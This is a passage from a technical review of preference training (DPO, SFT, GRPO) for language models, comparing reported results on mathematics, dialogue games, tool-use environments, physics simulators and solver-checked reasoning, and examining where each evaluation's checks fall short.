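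The Meta experiment shows only how the age of the responses affects one model on one kind of task. That model has 8 billion parameters and had to finish its reasoning within 2,048 tokens. Models that reason at length can write many times as much, which might make training less stable because the DPO margin adds up differences over every token. Larger models might also lose more or less from old responses. The experiment did not measure either effect.

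A single answer to a mathematics problem also differs from an episode of many turns. In such an episode, a small change in the policy's first action can lead to states that none of the stored episodes contain, so a delay of 100 updates that does no harm on mathematics could be harmful. However, long episodes take a long time to generate, and Lanchantin and colleagues point out that semi-online training lets the model keep learning during that time.

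### Short answers and narrow choices

When Lanchantin and colleagues trained online on mathematics with a frozen reference model, some runs collapsed into very short responses, and accuracy on the validation problems fell as the responses got shorter.

At the start of training, the model's short responses were correct more often than its long ones. The chosen responses therefore tended to be shorter, and DPO can lower its loss on such pairs just by favoring shorter responses. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that the split between very short and very long responses contributed to the collapse. Faster training made the collapse more likely. In stable runs, where the reference model was updated, responses gradually grew longer.

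The policy also became much less varied. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. With two possible tokens, it is 0.69 nats if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a 99% probability. In the mathematics experiments, average entropy fell sharply under semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO. It did not fall in the offline run, but that is because it was measured on stored responses from the original model, so the offline policy may have narrowed as well. Adding a reward for entropy to the loss did not reliably keep entropy stable at any of the four strengths tested. Entropy fell less in the chat experiments.

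A narrow policy can still score well with one attempt per problem, but it makes further learning harder because a group of nearly identical responses seldom yields a preference pair.

DPO training on mathematics also sometimes diverged without warning. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced this by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. When epsilon is tiny, Adam takes steps of roughly the same size even if the gradient is close to zero, so it can amplify noise.

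The SFT term that had been so important for Pang and colleagues brought no benefit here, because the chosen responses were not losing much probability without it. *Building Math Agents* even reports lower scores with the term, and attributes them to a collapse in the variety of the model's responses. That team had already trained its model for three epochs of SFT. The term probably helps most when the chosen responses are losing probability or when the model can still learn a lot by imitating them. Pang and colleagues' older Llama model met both conditions on GSM8K.

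### Mathematics against chat

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested each trained model on the other kind of task. All the runs below used online DPO, with a checker for mathematics and a reward model for chat:

| Training | Math500 | AMC23 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 62.3 |
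| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 57.1 |

Training only on chat cut the Math500 score by 12 points. Training on mathematics first did not prevent this, since a later round of chat training left the model at 33.3%, below its starting score. Both drops came from training on the reward model's preferences. Training with the checker did not lower the chat score, and the mathematics-only model gained 7 points on Arena-Hard.

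Lanchantin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is no real transfer between the tasks, because the gain is small compared with the 23 points from chat training. They note that the chat benchmarks include some mathematics and programming requests, which may account for the gain. The table also covers only chat and mathematics, so it can't show whether other abilities suffered.

Training on chat and mathematics together kept almost all of the mathematics gain and beat chat-only training on Arena-Hard. That advantage may come partly from having more chat data, since the chat-only model saw 1,000 different prompts and the mixed run had 50,000. The result of training on chat and then mathematics is harder to explain that way, because the second stage added only mathematics problems and the Arena-Hard score still rose from 50.4 to 62.3.

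### Seven hundred sums

All these experiments trained on thousands of problems similar to those in at least one of their tests. *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*, an undated anonymous submission to a language-processing conference, makes the bolder claim that training on about 700 sums, each with an answer of at most four digits, can improve a small model's reasoning on much harder problems.

The method, R3, starts with the model's own answer to a maths problem. A checker tests the result and the format. If either is wrong, a much stronger model (Amazon Nova Premier or DeepSeek-R1) criticises the answer and rewrites it. Once a rewrite passes the check, it becomes the chosen response and the model's answer becomes the rejected one. The model trains on this pair and tries the problem again, for up to five cycles. An optional round of supervised fine-tuning follows.

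In R3, the final check is deterministic, but a large model writes the chosen responses, so the small model also learns to imitate the large one. The submission's description of the feedback as fully deterministic therefore applies only to the check. The check also accepts some responses that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A manual review of 164 cases found this in 23 of the first accepted rewrites, and in 8 after further cycles.

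The abstract gives three improvements for Qwen2.5-7B: from 83.1% to 88.6% on GSM8K, from 20% to 30% on the 2025 AIME (a difficult competition with short numerical answers), and from 40.7% to 53.3% on joining last letters. No single model achieved all three. The results for each teacher look less impressive:

| Test | Before | Taught by Nova Premier | Taught by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.1 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
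| Math500 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| AMC23, ten tries | 77.5 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| AIME 2024, ten tries | 30.0 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, ten tries | 20.0 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| Joining last letters | 40.7 | 53.3 | 40.7 |

The improvement on school word problems looks real. On competition problems, five of the six AMC and AIME results fell, and the sixth rose by three problems out of 30. These tests are too small to prove that R3 does harm, but they don't support the claim about harder reasoning. The rise of one or two points on Math500 is also within sampling error.

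The gains may not depend on DPO. With Nova Premier as the teacher, DPO without SFT reached 87.5% on GSM8K and 66.2% on Math500, while SFT on the final rewrites without DPO reached 87.6% and 65.0%. The two methods differed more on new sums with longer answers. For five-digit answers, just beyond the training range, DPO alone lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 56.5%, SFT alone raised it to 65.5%, and the two together raised it to 72%.

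Another run replaced the arithmetic problems with 350 formal logic problems that involved no calculation. The model's GSM8K score still rose to 85.6%, a gain about half as large as the one from arithmetic. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something other than better calculation, perhaps from writing out solutions in a more orderly way.

The submission's most striking result is Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement from 6.0% to 71.6% on Math500. The model often failed to follow the test's instructions before training, and it scored zero on two simpler tasks for the same reason. It could probably already solve many of the problems, and the training taught it to format its answers so that the checker accepted them.

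## Experiments in games, tool environments and physics simulators

In a dialogue game or a tool sandbox, unlike a mathematics problem that ends after one response, each action changes what the model sees next, and the checker's result for an episode covers many decisions. The model also has to keep to a strict format throughout, because one malformed move can end a game. Horst and colleagues compared SFT, DPO and GRPO under these conditions and found that DPO undid part of what the model had learned from SFT.

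### SFT, DPO and GRPO in Playpen

In Taboo, one of Playpen's 15 dialogue games, one player describes a word without using forbidden words, and another player guesses it. The game master checks the clue for forbidden words and compares the guess with the target. Seven games supplied the training data: Taboo, three variants of Wordle, ImageGame, Reference Game and Private-Shared. The in-domain test used new instances of these seven games, and the out-of-domain test used the other eight, which include Codenames and an adventure game.

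The score in both tests is the clemscore:

$$\text{clemscore}=\frac{(\text{average percentage of episodes played})\times(\text{average quality of those episodes})}{100}$$

An episode counts as played if it reaches a valid end, even a loss, without the game master aborting it. Quality usually measures success at the task. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played 58.50% of the in-domain episodes with an average quality of 33.15, and multiplying the two gives a clemscore of 19.39. A model that always follows the rules but plays badly can therefore score the same as one that plays well but often breaks the format.

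For SFT, the model imitated successful episodes that many models had played. Shorter training generalised better, so Horst and colleagues stopped after 700 steps. They ran DPO on the SFT model, once with trajectory-level pairs and once with turn-level pairs. For GRPO, the model played each game eight times from the same start, with the game's own quality score as the reward. They ran GRPO from both the original model and the SFT model.

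They also tested abilities the games did not train. Below, "general questions" combines two tests of reasoning and knowledge, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), and "instruction following" is the IFEval score.

| Training | In-domain games | Out-of-domain games | General questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8 billion parameters** | | | | |
| None | 19.39 | 24.58 | 41.86 | 76.88 |
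| SFT | 40.11 | 22.53 | 29.95 | 67.25 |
| SFT, then trajectory-level DPO | 32.33 | 19.50 | 26.57 | 68.39 |
| SFT, then turn-level DPO | 33.29 | 20.96 | 28.97 | 70.76 |
| GRPO | 24.89 | 33.92 | 41.52 | 76.67 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 24.30 | 31.81 | 42.82 | 75.77 |
| **70 billion parameters** | | | | |
| None | 37.24 | 47.37 | 60.56 | 85.16 |
| SFT | 53.60 | 54.40 | 44.91 | 79.38 |
| SFT, then trajectory-level DPO | 36.92 | 45.46 | 38.78 | 82.26 |
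| SFT, then turn-level DPO | 38.68 | 50.65 | 44.86 | 85.68 |

On the trained games, SFT raised the 8B model's score by 21 points, and turn-level DPO then lowered it by 7, leaving a net gain of 14 over the untrained model. At 70 billion parameters, SFT added 16 points, but turn-level DPO removed 15 of them and trajectory-level DPO removed all of them. Scores on unseen games also fell after DPO in every case, by 1.6 to 8.9 points.

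DPO sometimes lowered only one part of the clemscore. After turn-level DPO, the 8B model played about as many in-domain episodes to a valid end as before (71.90% against 70.48%), but their quality dropped from 56.91 to 46.29. Trajectory-level DPO reduced the share of episodes the 70B model played from 81.57% to 52.44%, while the quality of those it did play rose from 65.71 to 70.41. Some of that rise may be because the aborted episodes were the harder ones.

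DPO caused much less of the loss outside the games than SFT did. SFT lowered the 8B model's score on general questions by 12 points, and turn-level DPO lowered it by only one more. In the 70B model, turn-level DPO left the general-question score unchanged and brought instruction following back to slightly above the untrained level. That recovery would make sense if many of the rejected turns broke a format rule, since the pairs would then have trained the model to follow instructions. Trajectory-level DPO reduced general-question scores more than turn-level DPO did at both sizes.

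### What the GRPO comparison can show

Horst and colleagues conclude that only GRPO training on the games carried over to unseen games and left other skills intact. The out-of-domain scores support this for the 8B model. But on the trained games, GRPO starting from the original model gained only 5.5 points, so a developer who cares only about those games would choose SFT.

The fairest comparison with DPO starts GRPO from the same SFT model. GRPO then lost almost 16 points on the trained games, an even larger drop than DPO's, but gained 9 on unseen games and 13 on general questions. The two GRPO models had similar final scores in every column of the table, as if GRPO had undone most of the SFT. The order of training therefore matters for both methods, since neither improved the trained skill of a model that had just learned it by imitation.

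The two methods also differed in training data and feedback. GRPO learned from fresh episodes played by the model itself, while the DPO pairs came from a fixed collection of games played by many other models. GRPO's reward also distinguished better wins from worse ones, whereas the DPO pairs only contrasted successes with failures. On mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found that using fresh responses closed the gap between DPO and GRPO. Playpen includes no online DPO run, so its results don't show whether the same would happen in games.

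A smaller mismatch is that the in-domain test included Private-Shared, but DPO used no pairs from that game. This can't explain the whole 10.6-point decline of the 8B model after turn-level DPO, because quality in Private-Shared alone would have had to fall by about 74 points to lower the seven-game average that much.

Horst and colleagues suspect that likelihood displacement caused the falling scores. This is reasonable for a model trained on a fixed set of other models' responses, but the scores alone can't confirm it. A model that overfits to poor labels, such as those on weak turns in won games, would also play worse. The team lacked the computing power to run GRPO on the 70B model, so GRPO's advantage is untested at that size.

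### The LM Playschool Challenge

In 2026, the LM Playschool Challenge invited other teams to study these questions. Participants could start from any model and train it in any way, though the organisers encouraged them to use interaction data and one of the Qwen3.5 models, which range from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The organisers tested every entry on games that participants had not seen and measured its improvement over its starting model.

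Li entered a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. It first went through SFT on successful episodes from 16 games, then through three rounds of turn-level DPO on Wordle alone. Two rounds used corrupted guesses and the third used branching, the constructions described earlier with the CRANE position. During development, Li measured the clemscore on 67 public episodes and also repeated the stages in a more controlled series on one machine:

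| After this stage | Development series | Controlled series |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.05 | |
| SFT on all games | 43.85 | 44.09 |
| DPO on repeated guesses and wrong lengths | 46.83 | 45.58 and 45.94 (two runs) |
| DPO on invalid words and double answers | 45.52 | 47.28 |
| DPO on branching pairs | 48.52 | 45.21 |
| Scaling the weight change | 50.43 | |

SFT added about 31 points. The three rounds of DPO together added 4.7 points in one series and 1.1 in the other. The first round helped in both series, but the second and third each helped in one and hurt in the other. Some of this is measurement noise. Three evaluations of identical weights gave scores from 43.35 to 44.09, and retraining adds more variation.

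Li's noise estimate came from a software fault. The original recipe included a second SFT stage and a GRPO stage, and both ran to completion without changing any weights. During the GRPO stage, the program logged nonzero gradients and then discarded them. In a corrected rerun, GRPO added 1.5 points, about as much as the smallest DPO gain.

The DPO rounds reduced the model's repeated guesses in three public Wordle games from an average of three per game to zero. After the third round, the model completed all three games without breaking a format rule, but it never found the word. This result is unsurprising because the chosen guess in a corrupted pair only had to be better than a damaged copy of itself.

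### Scaling the weight change

Li's last step involved no training. He had used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights $W_{\mathrm{base}}$ fixed and learns a compact change $\Delta$ to add to them. The final model uses only part of that change:

$$W(s)=W_{\mathrm{base}}+s\,\Delta$$

Setting $s=0$ gives the original model and $s=1$ the fully trained one. Li looked for the value that scored best on conventional tests while keeping the clemscore above a chosen minimum, and settled on $s=0.85$. The idea is that the first 85% of the change may bring most of the benefit in games, while the last 15% harms other abilities more than it helps in games.

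Scaling shrinks every part of the change, including the parts a developer wants to keep. In the same three public Wordle games, the scaled model again guessed a word of the wrong length, and the game master aborted all three. The first round of DPO had targeted this error. Other games made up for the loss, so the total clemscore did not fall.

In the official evaluation, the public clemscore rose from 10.67 for the untrained model to 38.92. The static score, which combines five conventional tests, was 44.14 against 44.24, so general ability looks almost perfectly preserved. The individual tests show that it was not:

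| Test | Before training | Submitted model |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 0.00 | 30.47 |
| CLadder (cause and effect) | 48.51 | 46.53 |
| EQ-Bench (emotions in dialogue) | 64.78 | 56.43 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 68.52 | 51.85 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 40.71 | 38.05 |

Scores fell on every test except BBH, and the average without BBH dropped from 55.6 to 48.2. The untrained model scored exactly zero on BBH, which suggests that the checker rejected the format of its answers. If so, much of the BBH gain that offset the other losses may have come from learning the format.

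The official results do not show which training stage caused these losses. In the controlled series, though, the static score fell from about 44 for the untrained model to 39.88 after SFT, then rose to 41.54 after the last round of DPO. As in Playpen, other abilities declined mainly during SFT, and turn-level DPO did not make the decline worse.

### When whole dialogues replace single turns

Li had earlier applied DPO to the whole remainder of each dialogue, starting from the SFT model. With 3,973 pairs, the clemscore fell to 12.35, lower than before any training. The model began to write introductory sentences before its moves, which broke the rules of Wordle, Codenames and other games. When the chosen dialogues were restricted to those from six stronger models, 1,337 pairs remained and the score was 25.76. The model then played all six episodes of the guessing game GuessWhat but won none.

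Li attributes the difference to what each pair contrasts, which is a single decision in a turn-level pair and the whole remaining game in a dialogue pair. That account fits the theory of what happens after the first differing token, but the experiments did not isolate length, because the dialogue pairs came from many games and source models, while the turn-level pairs came from Wordle and used rule-generated errors. Playpen's trajectory-level DPO used about 10,000 pairs without a comparable collapse on the 8B model, so whole-dialogue pairs do not always destroy a model's ability to follow the format.

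More turn-level DPO at the end did not help either. Li trained the scaled model separately on the solver corrections alone, the solver and GPT-5.5 corrections together, 675 corrections covering a wider set of failures, and 500 of the loosely matched pairs from similar positions. Scores ranged from 44.15 to 48.92, compared with 50.43 before the extra training. Training the earlier SFT model on the solver and GPT-5.5 corrections lowered its score to 27.20, though that run also used a different learning rate and number of passes through the data.

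### Entries with and without DPO

Four entries started from the same 2B model, which makes them easier to compare than the rest. Li gives the official results:

| Entry | Training | Public games | Hidden in-domain | Hidden out-of-domain | Static score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | None | 10.67 | 13.41 | 3.72 | 44.24 |
| Li | SFT, DPO, scaling | 38.92 | 41.17 | 7.88 | 44.14 |
| GuidePlay | SFT | 46.66 | 46.26 | 10.25 | 42.30 |
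| DAIR sft-v1 | SFT | 46.01 | 46.57 | 15.62 | 44.35 |
| DAIR sft-dpo-v2 | SFT and DPO, judging by its name | 49.60 | 50.75 | 14.56 | 43.53 |

Both entries that used only SFT scored higher than Li's model on all three sets of games, so better imitation data can matter more than a DPO stage. However, the entry with DPO in its name had the highest in-domain score.

DAIR's later entry, sft-dpo-v2, scores 3.6 points higher than its earlier one, sft-v1, on public games and 4.2 higher on hidden in-domain games, but 1.1 lower on unseen games and 0.8 lower on the static tests. Li describes sft-v1 as trained only by SFT, but gives only the name and scores of sft-dpo-v2. The two models may also differ in their SFT stage, so the 4.2-point gain is at most suggestive evidence that DPO helps on trained tasks.

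GuidePlay shows that training on single turns can help even without rejected responses. In *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, Huq and Madhyastha (2026) first trained the model on whole successful episodes, which raised the share of episodes played on the public development set from 29% to 86%. They then split the successful episodes into about 106,000 single turns and trained the model to produce the next action from the history. The share of episodes played hardly changed, but quality rose from 53.46 to 63.65 and the clemscore from 45.76 to 53.32.

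The second stage gave clean, short actions a weight of about 1.00 and longer ones about 0.85. With equal weights, the clemscore was 46.18, about seven points lower, which is a large difference for such a mild change. Either short actions matter a great deal in these games, or single training runs measured on the small public set can differ by several points. If the second explanation is even partly right, Li's DPO gains of one to three points are hard to tell from chance.

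In the last stage, a larger model scored 1,000 of the turns and wrote faulty answers for another 100 examples. The small model received each faulty answer in its prompt and learned to replace it with the original correct action. Errors can therefore be used for SFT as well as DPO. The final model scored 57.12, compared with 54.71 for a matched run without these 1,100 examples. It scored only 46.66 on the public games in the official evaluation, which used new episodes.

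Starting from a stronger model made progress harder. All four 2B entries improved on unseen game families, though from a very low base, while all seven entries that started from 4B to 27B models did worse on those families than the models they started from. One team's 27B model fell from 43.51 to 30.02. The teams used a variety of methods, so these results are better evidence about training on these games than about DPO.

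SFT alone also sometimes did little for a 4B model. harshavaishnav's *Qwen3.5-4B LoRA SFT for the LM Playschool Challenge* reports that clemscore on the public test rose from 37.33 to 38.03, while static score fell from 52.07 to 48.07. When Li used SFT to train a 4B model on 700 successful episodes played by other models, its clemscore fell from 40.75 to 24.36. Training on 303 successful dialogues that the model had played itself lowered it only to 35.06. The two datasets differed in size as well as source, but the results strengthen the suspicion that other models' transcripts contributed to the problems in Playpen's DPO experiment.

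### Decisions in restorable tool environments

Results were better in an experiment where the model generated its own alternatives and a program measured the outcome of each. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to complete tasks by calling software tools. The earlier work it cites includes ETO (2024), which learned from pairs of successful and failed trajectories, and Agent Q (2024), which used search to derive finer comparisons. The *Davinci-Tool* method compares single decisions, which requires restoring the environment to an earlier state.

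The environments are synthetic software systems with records, tools and rules. One task asks the model to use the content of a note about a vendor call to update a reminder on a phone, after checking who owns the reminder. Each task comes with a set of small programs that check the requirements, and the model succeeds only if every check passes. Yuan and colleagues first ran SFT on 30,395 successful trajectories, which a larger model had generated, and then built the preference pairs as follows:

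1. The SFT model attempts a task, and the program saves the environment's state at several decision points.
2. The program restores one of these states, and the model samples other actions from the same visible history.
3. The model finishes each branch by always choosing its most likely next token.
4. The checks run on each finished branch. If two different actions led to different results, they form a pair.

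DPO then trained only on the two actions, not on what followed them. The whole procedure gave 1,150 pairs, about one for every 76 in Playpen's turn-level set. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail service | 68.7 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| τ²-bench, telecom service | 36.0 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| BFCL, all multi-turn tasks | 30.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
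| BFCL, missing parameter | 25.5 | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| BFCL, missing function | 17.0 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| MCP-Atlas | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

SFT accounted for at least 90% of the total improvement on each benchmark. DPO added 3.1 points to the τ²-bench average, 2.2 to BFCL and 3.4 to MCP-Atlas. The MCP-Atlas test had 89 tasks, so 3.4 points is three more solved tasks. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but all three benchmarks improved. The most convincing gain was on tasks where the user leaves out a necessary detail, though DPO slightly lowered the score on related tasks where a needed tool is missing.

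The benchmarks used tasks and environments that were not in training, so DPO's gains carried over to new tool-use tasks. In Playpen, DPO lowered scores even on new instances of the games used in training. Yuan and colleagues used far fewer pairs, but their model had produced both actions in every pair, and they labelled each action by actually continuing the task from it. Playpen's pairs had neither advantage. Yuan and colleagues also used a much larger base model, with 30 billion parameters in total rather than 8 billion, so the way the pairs were built may not explain the whole difference.

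Always choosing the most likely token in step 3 removes one source of noise, because random sampling no longer affects whether a branch wins or loses. But the label then reflects only the model's single most likely continuation, so an action counts as bad if that continuation fails, even if most others would have succeeded. The label is still useful for a model that will also choose the most likely token in practice, but it may become outdated as soon as training changes the model's later decisions.

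The main results don't include a model given additional SFT on the successful branches, so it is unclear how much the rejected actions contributed. All three benchmarks measure tool use, so they don't show whether DPO changed the model's general knowledge or instruction following.

### Conflicting criteria in physics simulators

Physics simulators have provided preference pairs for models that generate human movement. These are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a motion remains, so the evidence bears on language models only indirectly. The probability of a complete motion is hard to compute. DPO for diffusion models therefore compares errors in restoring a motion from a noisy copy. If $e_\theta(x)$ and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ are the squared errors of the trained model and the reference model on motion $x$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta R)$ with

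$$R=\big(e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+)-e_\theta(x^+)\big)-\big(e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-)-e_\theta(x^-)\big)$$

$R$ grows as the trained model gets better at restoring the chosen motion relative to the rejected one, so it serves as the difference in log-ratios.

Zhang, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMoDPO*, generated several motions for each text description and ran each one through a fixed controller that moves a simulated body. Motions that look fine on screen can make this body slide or fall. They compared the results on how far the controller had to depart from the motion, how much the feet slid, how well the result matched the text, and, for some tasks, how closely selected joints followed a given path. A trained network scored the match to the text, so the checks were not entirely rule-based. A motion became the preferred example in a pair only if it beat the other on every criterion.

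A baseline with the DPO weight set to zero imitated the chosen motions and ignored the rejected ones. This isolates what the rejected motions add, which the tool experiment could not do. On the path-following task, the error fell from 0.1998 to 0.1536 with imitation alone and to 0.1298 with DPO and imitation together. A measure of jerkiness fell from 115 to 93 with imitation alone and to 62 with both. Generating new pairs from the updated model also reduced the error, from 0.1421 after one round to 0.1298 after three. When the starting model had already learned to follow several joints at once, DPO lowered the error only from 0.0938 to 0.0923.

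Requiring a win on every criterion avoids contradictory labels but discards many pairs. Suppose twelve motions have scores on four unrelated criteria. They form 66 pairs, and the chance that the same motion wins on all four criteria in a given pair is $2\times(1/2)^4=1/8$, so about eight pairs remain. If the criteria conflict, for example because steadier motions tend to match the text less well, even fewer remain.

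*From Digital Human Interactions to Physics-Based Humanoid Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate DPO loss for each of five criteria to train a model that generates movements for two people, such as a handshake. A simulator measures the forces between the bodies. Each criterion has its own set of preference pairs: tracking error, friction, floating above the ground, whether the right contact occurs, and the quality of that contact. Training minimises a weighted sum of the five losses. For tracking, friction and floating, the chosen motion must do better than the rejected one on that criterion and also match the text better. If doing better on the criterion were unrelated to matching the text better, half of the 66 pairs would qualify for each of these three sets.

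On one of their two base models, the separate losses did better than standard DPO, which in turn did better than SFT on most measures:

| Error measure (lower is better) | Before training | SFT | Standard DPO | Separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot skating | 7.27 | 6.57 | 6.04 | 5.67 |
| Floating | 22.40 | 21.54 | 20.96 | 18.58 |
| Bodies passing through each other | 10.69 | 13.12 | 9.85 | 8.42 |
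| Contact force error | 577 | 544 | 491 | 428 |

Chen and colleagues added the criteria one at a time, which revealed a conflict between them. Adding the floating pairs lowered floating from 19.85 to 18.81 but raised foot skating from 5.71 to 5.93. Adding the contact pairs then improved both measures and cut the force error by 14%. Each criterion also added training pairs, so some of the benefit may come from the extra data. A tool environment with separate checks for a correct result, permitted actions and cost could build its pairs in the same way, but the physics results do not show whether this would work for a language model.

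## Audits: whether the reasoning improves or only the answers

When accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the model may be solving problems it could never solve before, or solving the same problems more reliably. Its reasoning may also have become sounder, or it may have stayed poor while the answers improved. Repeated attempts at each problem can distinguish new solutions from greater reliability, but only checking the steps can show whether the reasoning is sound.

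### Counting repeated attempts

When a model attempts each problem several times, researchers report two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$ and pass^k is $p^k$. For each measure, the score on a test is the average over its problems.

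Two models that take a test with only two problems can have the same accuracy and differ in everything else:

| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 94% | 6% |

If training raises model B's success rate to 90% on both problems, its accuracy rises by 40 points and its pass^4 rises from 6% to 66%, even though it has not learned to solve any new problems.

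A high pass@k is useful when a checker can pick out the successful attempt, as in theorem proving. Someone who asks once and can't check the answer needs a high pass^k. Guessing also inflates pass@k. Picking at random among four options gives a pass@4 of 68% and a pass^4 of 0.4%.

### Reasoning that a solver can run

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write part of their reasoning in a form that a program can check. The model translates a problem into SMT-LIB, a formal language for logic and arithmetic, and sends the code to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. Z3 returns "sat" if they can, "unsat" if they can't, and an error message if the code is faulty. The model may revise its code several times before it answers. To prove that a conclusion follows from some premises, it sends Z3 the premises and the negation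 of the conclusion. If the result is "unsat", the premises can't all be true while the conclusion is false.

The training data came from a larger model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, which attempted about 3,000 logic problems, and a few from other sources, at least three times each. A program sorted the attempts into three grades:

- Gold attempts (10,785) reached the right answer, finished properly and included a working piece of code with real content from the problem.
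- Silver attempts (464) reached the right answer with weak formal support.
- Rejected attempts (2,995) were wrong, unfinished or malformed.

Three Qwen models were first fine-tuned on the Gold attempts (SFT), then trained with DPO on trajectory-level pairs in which a Gold attempt was preferred over a Silver or Rejected one. An answer checker would have discarded the Gold-Silver pairs as ties, so the Gold-Silver pairs compare only the quality of the formal work.

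The test had 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, and each model attempted every problem four times. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 85.6 | 97.0 | 64.1 |
| 4B | SFT | 96.0 | 99.5 | 89.2 |
| 4B | SFT, then DPO | 97.0 | 99.8 | 91.7 |
| 9B | None | 94.8 | 99.4 | 85.8 |
| 9B | SFT | 97.2 | 99.7 | 92.3 |
| 9B | SFT, then DPO | 97.7 | 99.8 | 93.4 |
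| 27B | None | 99.1 | 99.8 | 97.7 |
| 27B | SFT | 98.9 | 99.9 | 97.1 |
| 27B | SFT, then DPO | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.6 |

DPO improved every score, whereas training on whole-episode pairs in Playpen did not. For the two smaller models, though, SFT accounted for most of the improvement. It raised the 4B model's pass^4 by 25 points, and DPO added another 2.5.

DPO led to very few newly solved problems. At 4B, the SFT and DPO models both solved 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO model alone solved another 25, and the SFT model alone solved 8. These 33 problems may not reflect a difference in ability, because a model that solves a problem 40% of the time still fails four times in a row 13% of the time. The test also leaves little room for improvement, since the untrained 4B model already had a pass@4 of 97%, partly because many of the questions are multiple-choice.

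A smaller test of 180 problems, with up to 16 attempts at each, better shows what the whole training procedure added. The untrained 4B model had a pass@16 of 91.1% and the trained one 96.7%, a difference of about ten problems. Some of that gain comes from learning to use the tool. In one example, the untrained model wrote invalid code in all ten of its turns and never answered.

### What the solver leaves unchecked

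Ganguly and colleagues also report a verified-correct rate. An attempt counts if the answer is right, Z3 returned a verdict, at least one program contained a quarter or more of the problem's content words, and at least one was more than an empty shell. Averaged over datasets, DPO raised this rate by 5.0 points at 4B, 3.6 at 9B and 4.6 at 27B. In the same comparison, the 4B model's pass^4 rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.5 in the table above. Weighting can't explain the difference, because all but one of the benchmarks contribute 200 problems. The size of the reliability gain is therefore uncertain.

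The verified-correct rate has a weakness as a test, because its checks on content words and empty programs also selected the Gold attempts for training. A model trained to pass a check will probably score better on it, whether or not its reasoning has improved. The word check also counts words in comments, which Z3 ignores. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the comments, DPO added almost nothing to SFT's gain in the average share of matched words. The 4B model's share was 7.4 percentage points above the untrained model's after SFT and 8.1 points above it after DPO. At 27B, the increase was 3.9 points after SFT and 3.6 after DPO.

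More SFT might have done as well. On 1,000 problems from five harder benchmarks, they compared DPO with extra SFT that used the same amount of computation:

| 4B model | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5 | 71.5 | 40.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 71.8 | 43.9 |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1 | 70.0 | 44.0 |

DPO and extra SFT tie on reliability. DPO left pass@4 unchanged while extra SFT lowered it slightly, but a difference of 18 problems is weak evidence that DPO preserves coverage better.

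The biggest gap in the check is that Z3 solves the code it receives correctly but can't verify that the code represents the original problem. One test problem describes animals near a campus and asks whether Rockie is a turtle. The premises imply that Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel, but they don't rule out that a rabbit could also be a turtle, so the expected answer is "uncertain". The untrained 4B model added two premises, that rabbits are not turtles and that squirrels are not turtles. Z3 then correctly returned unsat for the claim that Rockie is a turtle, and the model answered "false". The mistake was detected because this answer didn't match the answer key. If the expected answer had been "false", the invented premises could have passed every check.

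Proof assistants have a similar gap, but they check everything after it. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B model to write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks each step. From the current state of a proof, the model proposes several next steps, called tactics. Lean runs each one and returns a new state, a finished proof or an error. After a successful search, each preference pair uses a tactic on the path to the proof as the chosen response and a tactic that caused an error in the same state as the rejected one. These are turn-level pairs with exactly matching histories, and both responses come from the policy's own search.

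Every rejected response is a tactic that Lean could not run. A tactic that runs but leads nowhere is never rejected, so the model learns from these pairs to avoid errors but not dead ends. The chosen tactic may also be unnecessary, since a valid proof can contain steps it doesn't need. Xin and colleagues set $\beta=10$, a hundred times the usual value, so a pair reaches a margin of 3 once its log-ratios differ by only 0.3 nats. Its gradient therefore fades after a small change, which limits how far one easy error can move the policy.

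The whole system proved 72.95% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics. That result reflects ten rounds of search and data collection, SFT on the accumulated proofs, a final round of DPO and a large search at test time, so it doesn't measure DPO's contribution. Only valid proofs count toward the score. In training, though, a valid proof can still prove the wrong statement, because a program translated many of the roughly 900,000 formal problems from ordinary mathematics and may have mistranslated some.

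### Training on answers alone

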